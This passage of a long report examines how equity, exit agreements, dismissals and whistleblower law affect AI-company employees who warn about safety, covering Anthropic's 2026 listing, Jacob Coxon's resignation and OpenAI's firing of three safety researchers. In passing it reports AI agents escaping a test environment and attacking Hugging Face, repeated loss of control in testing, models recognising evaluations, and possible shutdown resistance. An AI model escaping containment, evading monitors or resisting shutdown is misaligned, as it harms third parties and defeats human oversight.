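Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it filed publicly on 26 October. It priced the shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The base offering raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, which grew to $85.7 billion once its underwriters bought additional shares. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding,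 or $1.5 trillion if everyone with a right to shares received them.

Anthropic's shares lost much of their first-day gain within a day. They first closed 17.1% above the offer price, or at about $97, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. They ended the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's lock-up was unusually loose at the start. Employees other than the co-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to 35% more after the results for 2026. The seven co-founders must keep most of their stock for a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculated from the prospectus that staff and some other holders could sell up to 1.6 billion shares within 76 days.

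After those two opportunities, most employees will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. Many will then have to wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule lets executives share sensitive information with staff without worrying that they will trade on it. It also means an employee who decides to issue a warning cannot quickly sell her shares first.

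Employees also get a small say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for staff other than the co-founders. This stock has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. The co-founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the general vote. A trust chooses a majority of the board, and its members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule this trust.

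### How much employees hold

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* added the restricted stock units, valued everything at $83 a share and divided by 5,300 employees to get an average of almost $44 million. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has, because it doesn't account for the cost of exercising the options and a few early hires probably hold a large part of the total.

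By those figures, more than half the value of employees' options and stock units had not yet vested. At $83 a share, the vested options were worth roughly $87 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the unvested options and stock units were worth about $140 billion. These totals exclude shares that employees already owned outright.

Outside estimates of individual wealth vary. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. It also estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million, according to Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán*. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more, but it counts only vested equity, which may explain most of the difference. Both firms rely on models, and Reuters could not verify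 their results.

Many employees had already sold some of their shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer of about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share, for current and former employees and some other shareholders. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the November listing price.

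OpenAI has not listed its shares, so less is public about what its employees own. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu* reports that current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at about $500 billion. After OpenAI reorganised that month, its non-profit foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, but OpenAI did not say how much of it was the employees' share.

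### The price of a warning

Suppose an employee holds $2 million in vested shares and $1.5 million in unvested ones, and is thinking of publishing a warning about her company's safety testing. If the warning cuts the share price by 1%, her vested shares lose $20,000. If it also brings a 30% chance of dismissal, her expected loss of unvested shares is 0.3 × $1.5 million, or $450,000. The risk of dismissal costs her more than twenty times as much as the fall in the share price.

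More generally, let *V* be her vested shares, *U* her unvested shares, *d* the fall in the price as a fraction and *p* the chance of dismissal. The threat of dismissal matters more whenever *pU* is greater than *dV*. With her holdings and a 1% fall, any chance of dismissal above about 1.3% is enough. (The fall would also reduce the value of her unvested shares, by $15,000 if she kept them all, but this hardly changes the result.)

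One employee's warning would probably not lower the share price by even 1%, since 1% of Anthropic at the listing price was about $11 billion. Ordinary trading moves the price much more. The shares fell about 9% between the first and second day's close, which would have cost an employee with $2 million in vested stock around $180,000. An employee who keeps quiet is therefore more likely to be protecting her job and her unvested shares than the share price.

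A fall in the share price can sometimes cost an employee more than the risk of dismissal. Someone with $20 million vested and only $200,000 unvested would lose $200,000 from a 1% fall, but only $60,000 in expectation from a 30% chance of dismissal. The share price would also matter more if a warning led a government to ban the company's main product. A 25% fall would cost the employee in the first example $500,000. Someone who has already resigned has no job to lose, though her remaining shares can still fall in value.

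A sought-after researcher may lose less than the $450,000, because a rival might offer her a new share grant. But that offer would help her little if she thinks the whole industry is reckless.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was a 27-year-old British researcher with a background in mathematics. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

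He announced his departure in a long post on X, where he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to be careful. Nolan (2026) reported these charges in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

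In his post, Coxon also predicted that AI systems could soon hack anything and transform whole fields overnight, and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers used milder words in the press than in private. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed a long translation of the post.

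Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months short of the minimum for vesting. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. If his grant vested evenly over four years, waiting two more months would have given him an eighth of it. According to news reports at the time, Anthropic was expected to list as early as October at a value approaching $2 trillion. His willingness to give up the equity was evidence that he meant what he said.

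He kept his equity in OpenAI, however, and a scandal at Anthropic could help OpenAI, its main rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and the slowdown he asked for would probably reduce the value of its shares. His remaining stake therefore does not explain his warning well. Attention might also have been a reward, since the post had more than 115 million views within days.

Coxon's motives were more convincing than his evidence. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competition would make companies do later, and feared that events could already be out of control by the end of 2027. The one thing he reported from direct experience was that models now often recognise when people are testing them. Anthropic has confirmed this and warned investors that it limits the company's ability to assess whether its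 models are safe.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, but two of its senior researchers publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on model oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

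Their support makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. It also suggests that, for some warnings at Anthropic, 30% may be far too high an estimate of the chance of being fired. Reuters still described Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher three weeks later. But both men were expressing views close to those of their chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who revealed an embarrassing fact that Anthropic wanted to hide might be treated differently.

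### The General Electric engineers

On 2 February 1976 three company-employed critics in the nuclear industry, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. All three were managers, with more than fifty years at the company between them. General Electric also made jet engines and household appliances, so its share price depended much less on reactors than Anthropic's does on AI. The engineers gave up secure, well-paid careers in the only industry they knew well.

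Minor wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet. Later that month the three men testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They described design defects, human error and poor quality control, and argued that a serious accident was only a matter of time. Bridenbaugh had worked on a review of the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material during an accident. He doubted it could withstand all the forces an accident might produce.

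Supporters of nuclear power answered that regulators already knew about these problems. They pointed out that the engineers had links to Creative Initiative, a spiritual and social movement campaigning for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants. The three men had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate, but they were not neutral in that campaign.

The engineers achieved less than they wanted. In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. Days earlier the state legislature had passed milder laws, one of which blocked new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The engineers had added to the pressure for these laws, but so had a large citizens' campaign. The engineers then set up a consulting firm that advised governments and critics of nuclear projects, so they earned part of their living by warning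 about reactors.

Regulators later required changes to Mark I containments. In 2011, three reactors with containments of this type melted down at Fukushima, Japan, after a tsunami knocked out their power. The disaster renewed interest in Bridenbaugh's concerns but did not prove him right about the particular forces that had worried him in the 1970s. Still, he had named a component that other engineers could test and strengthen, while nobody can check Coxon's forecast of superintelligence in the same way.

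### When a warning helps to sell the product

Employees who hold shares can also gain from giving a warning. If a company's researchers say that its next model could hack anything, investors may conclude that the model will be very valuable. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of his claims, though others depended on the future.

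The accusation is more plausible for founders than for ordinary staff. If alarm raises the share price by 1%, an employee with $2 million in vested shares gains $20,000, which is little compensation for any risk to her job. A founder with $10 billion in shares gains $100 million and is unlikely to be dismissed for talking about the dangers of AI.

The content of a warning also matters. Saying that AI is dangerously powerful can make every company that builds it look impressive, unlike saying that a company's safety testing is inadequate or that the government should stop it from training new models. Coxon's post did stress how powerful AI would become, but the temporary ban he thought might be necessary would hurt the companies he criticised.

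In its prospectus, Anthropic warned the investors whose money it wanted that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown. Risks filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages to risks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) noted that few companies, if any, had told investors their technology might cause human extinction.

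Anthropic gave up little by making these warnings. American law requires companies to disclose important risks, and shareholders can sue those that don't. The filing often presents danger to the public as a business problem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes passages about models developing too fast for adequate safeguards, which "could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and takes extinction risk seriously, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing to look like a normal company.

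The prospectus also presents rapid progress as an advantage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that using AI to build better AI is central to its plans and that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. The National reported that, shortly before the listing, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public that self-improving AI could end in extinction while boasting about it to investors.

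The talk of extinction evidently did not put investors off, since they ordered several times as many shares as were available. It did not necessarily attract them either, because the 47% growth in Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter was enough reason to buy.

### Wealth as protection

Vested shares can also free people to speak. An employee who has sold $5 million of stock can live without a salary and pay a lawyer if the company threatens her. She may be better protected than most young physicists were in 1946, when few of them had savings or tenure. Mills observes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares. If so, the shares may have delayed their warnings but also made it easier for them to leave.

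This protection is greatest for people who have sold their shares, because they no longer have a stake in the company. A former insider who still holds $5 million in shares depends on the company's success. Anthropic's staged sales mean most employees will stay exposed to the share price for some time.

Most Anthropic employees are still waiting for much of their stock to vest. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four-fifths had joined within the previous 21 months. If their shares vest evenly over four years, none of these newer employees could have vested half of their first grant by then. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that few people leave Anthropic, because they know what leaving would cost them.

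## Secrecy agreements, dismissals and whistleblower law

Even AI researchers who can afford to resign have usually signed agreements that limit what they may say about their employer. The atomic scientists could be imprisoned for disclosing classified work during the war. AI employees who break their agreements are more likely to be dismissed or sued, and until May 2024 OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned. US law protects people who report many kinds of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

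### What employees may not say

A trade secret is information that a company keeps secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are the clearest example, since anyone who copies them has the model. The law protects trade secrets even if an employee has signed nothing, and stealing one can be a crime. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement covers much more, including facts with no commercial value, such as a team's decision to skip a test. A non-disparagement agreement covers opinions too. An arbitration clause sends disputes between employee and company to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so the public may never hear about them, even though the clause itself does not restrict speech.

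Suppose an engineer thinks her company's system for monitoring its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is unreliable.

| Restriction | A warning it would block | A warning it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Publishing the monitoring system's code to prove that agents can evade it | Saying that agents can evade the system, with no technical detail |
| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing that the system missed an attack in an unpublished test | Arguing from the company's published reports that the system is unreliable |
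| Non-disparagement agreement | Calling the system unreliable, even on the basis of published reports | Explaining why monitoring is hard for the whole industry |
| Arbitration clause | None | Any warning, though a private arbitrator would hear her case if the company fired her for it |

Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so an engineer can lose her job over a warning even if it breaks no agreement. Companies can also control what researchers publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

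In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, ruled against broad non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. A commentary in Fortune (2023) said the ruling would effectively invalidate these clauses if federal courts upheld it. But the labour law behind the ruling does not protect managers, and a later board can reverse it. OpenAI was still using such a clause more than a year after the ruling.

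### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed these terms on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She explained that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (Piper, 2024).

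A standard letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested shares, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI resisted requests for more time. It told one person who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening equity people had already earned was "egregious and unusual".

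Most people signed the agreement. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he had almost no way to sell. The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity also let it cut to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI did not take the equity in the end, but his refusal was still a costly signal because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

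The day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his second claim harder to believe. Altman had signed the founding documents containing the equity clauses in April 2023, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed a letter with the 60-day deadline. His signature does not prove that Altman read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses were included without his knowledge. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

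OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it would not cancel their vested shares or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also dropped those terms from its standard exit papers. The release excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret. Vox also wanted a promise that critics could take part in share sales, but OpenAI said only that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change.

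Former employees who signed the agreement could not mention it, so until Piper's article, outsiders could not know that it might explain a former employee's silence.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protection was little help because it focused on illegal activity.

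The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns with these bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

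Of the letter's requests, companies have gone furthest on the first, which concerns non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement terms before the letter came out. Anthropic, in the October 2024 version of its safety policy, promised that any such clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

They have only partly met the second request. By August 2024 OpenAI had an "Integrity Line" for employees' concerns, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for more detail about it, according to CapEdge. Five senators had written to Altman in July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies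 against retaliation and asked whether it followed the same rules. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to let staff report certain dangers anonymously inside the company. A company hotline does not satisfy the second request, because an employee who distrusts her managers would still have to trust them to run it.

The third principle is hard to judge from outside. Some employees, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, criticise their companies bluntly in public. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth, which would require it to promise in advance not to punish some leaks.

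### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI let examine its records of the attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", later used in the July employee statement, for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

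OpenAI first said that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, Common Dreams reported on 1 October, citing The Wall Street Journal. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. The company replied that a thorough investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports OpenAI's further claims that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

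The three researchers called the reasons pretexts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and never told him what he had said wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that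 access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

Both accounts could be partly true. Employers who want a pretext for firing someone often use a real rule that they would have overlooked for someone else. Proof that the researchers broke a policy would therefore not settle why OpenAI fired them. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same thing. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so it presumably thinks the researchers did something worse, but by 9 October it had not published evidence of that.

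OpenAI had tolerated strong public criticism from these researchers. In posts collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and happy to be allowed to say so. This counts against the idea that the company fired them simply for speaking out. But a long conversation with an outside investigator can reveal internal information that an opinion on X does not. The exit agreements are also a reason not to take OpenAI's assurances on trust, though the researchers have an interest in clearing their names.

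The dismissals can discourage other employees from working closely with outside evaluators, even if they were justified. If an employee with $1.5 million in unvested shares used to put the risk of dismissal for such work at 5% and now puts it at 15%, her expected loss rises from $75,000 to $225,000. Clear rules would reduce the risk, and the three researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

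Earlier dismissals had also been disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to its board. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who warned about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the engineer sued in June 2026, claiming xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot. It is hard to infer a pattern from such cases because nobody outside the companies knows how many people raised similar concerns and kept their jobs.

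### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses legal dangers

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco notices in June 2026 that her company's test environment has a hidden route to the internet, and that a model under test could probably find it. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then tells a government agency, and the company fires her.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it covers only government employees. The engineer could have used it if she had found the same flaw at a government laboratory. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. At a listed company like Google's parent, Alphabet, she might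 argue that the company had misled investors about its testing, but OpenAI has no listed shares.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Most state whistleblower laws also require the employee to believe that someone is breaking the law. New York is an exception, but the engineer works in California. She would therefore have to say which law her company's careless testing broke, and in June 2026 that was far from obvious.

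California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

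No court has ruled on these claims. If Bonta wins, a future engineer could argue much more confidently that a badly isolated test is illegal. An employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation does not have to be right about the law, but few engineers would want to risk their jobs on their own reading of public nuisance law.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers, has been in force since January 2026. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

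The engineer's protection would therefore depend on how much harm she could reasonably expect. As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face attack did nowhere near that much damage, but the legal test is the risk beforehand. She has a strong argument if the model could shut down a power grid, but probably not if she fears only that it will steal another AI company's files.

She might have another option, because SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. If the company's framework promised isolated tests, she could report the broken promise without predicting any deaths. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they say the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophe threshold.

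SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone who trains models and notices a flaw by chance may have no protection. The law protects covered employees' reports only if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Korbak's conversations with METR would be hard to protect under this law, even if they were the reason for his dismissal.

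If the engineer sues, she first has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This rule could help her a great deal if she suspects a pretext, because the company has the records of how it treated other employees.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to keep their models secure, so poor preparation for a model's escape may already be illegal in Europe. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who have reasonable grounds to report a breach, including one that has not happened but is very likely to. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the danger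 is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The engineer's warning is about an internal test, so she would have a better case if the model were already on sale in Europe. She also works in San Francisco and would probably struggle to use European employment law against an American employer. A colleague in the company's Paris or Dublin office would have a stronger case.

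### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would be protected when reporting security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar clauses, agreed before any dispute arises, that force employees into arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

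This bill would protect the engineer well. She could name the model, the test environment and the likely way out of it, and her manager's inaction would be evidence that the company had failed to respond. A broader warning, such as Jacob Coxon's about superintelligence, might not be specific enough.

Courts have already applied the "substantial and specific danger" test to government employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. The test did not require her to show that a disaster was coming. A federal appeals court ruled in her favour in 2010, and she got her job back in 2011. Even under a good law, a case can take years, and most people cannot go seven years without a salary.

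The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley sought unanimous consent for the original bill, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the beginning of December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for AI safety laws, but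 considers the scope and timing uncertain because the President belongs to the other party.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Publishing details of a security hole before the company has fixed it helps attackers, and perhaps the next model that tries to escape. Employees may also see users' private conversations or colleagues' email. OpenAI said of the three dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and any company holding such material could fairly say the same.

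Some members of Congress want tighter controls on insiders. A Senate bill would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon more about their security (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). They would have to explain how they vet staff, limit access and prevent the theft of model weights (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). They would also have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. Senator Jim Banks, a sponsor, said adversaries were working to steal American AI technology and that the bill would help stop insider threats.

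These reasons justify strict rules for weights, passwords, unfixed security holes and personal data, but not a lifelong ban on criticism, since calling a company's safety plan inadequate doesn't help anyone steal a model. They also don't justify stopping an employee from telling a regulator that a test environment is unsafe, because the regulator can keep the technical details secret and still order the company to fix the problem.

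Software security researchers have long used a compromise in which they report a flaw to the company privately and give it a set period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. An AI engineer could do the same with an unsafe test environment and leave out anything that would help an attacker. This would not suit every case, because some dangers are too urgent for a 90-day wait and some flaws have no quick fix. A regulator with technical staff could decide when to shorten or extend the period.

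Disclosures to outside evaluators need different rules, because an investigation may be useless unless employees can show the evaluators confidential material. A company could list in advance what its staff may share with each evaluator, require the evaluator to protect it, and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases in writing. If OpenAI had such rules, it could show Korbak which one he broke, or he could show that he had followed them.

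## Dependence on company computers, models and records

A researcher who leaves a frontier AI company returns her laptop and loses access to its newest models, training records and incident logs. She still understands the field, but her knowledge of the company's work starts to go out of date that day. An expert who never joined relies on whatever access the company gives or sells, and the kind of access determines which of the company's safety claims she can check.

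### Levels of access

Anyone can use an example to show that a public chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and other people can try to repeat it. Showing that such failures are rare is much harder. If a model behaves badly once in 10,000 conversations, a person who has 100 conversations with it has about a 1% chance of seeing the bad behavior.

Paid programming access, usually called an API, lets a researcher send requests automatically. With 30,000 requests, her chance of catching the same behaviour rises to 95%. She can usually also choose a fixed version of the model, whereas the company may change its chatbot at any time. But companies often hide the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers, and separate filters may block a test. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each relaxed some of these safeguards for the other, according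 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, but ordinary customers do not get this help.

Companies can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would close access to Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton counted about 100 research papers that had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex open to them.

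Outsiders have still made important discoveries with paid access. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used a paid OpenAI service open to the public to further train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers found a weaker version of the effect in models anyone could download.

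A researcher who downloads a model's weights can study its internal calculations and test how easily further training removes its safeguards, and nobody can take her copy away. The weights do not include the training data, though a few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish that too. Her results may not apply to a company's larger, closed model.

Some outside testers get models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the final candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought.

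An outsider needs company records, and people to explain them, to establish whether a model's training rewarded cheating or how often the model has misbehaved inside the company. Testing the finished model cannot establish either. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers with this kind of relationship to a company can still disagree with it publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and questions made it weak evidence about overall risk.

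| Access | What an outsider can check | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Whether someone can talk it into giving dangerous help | That such failures are rare |
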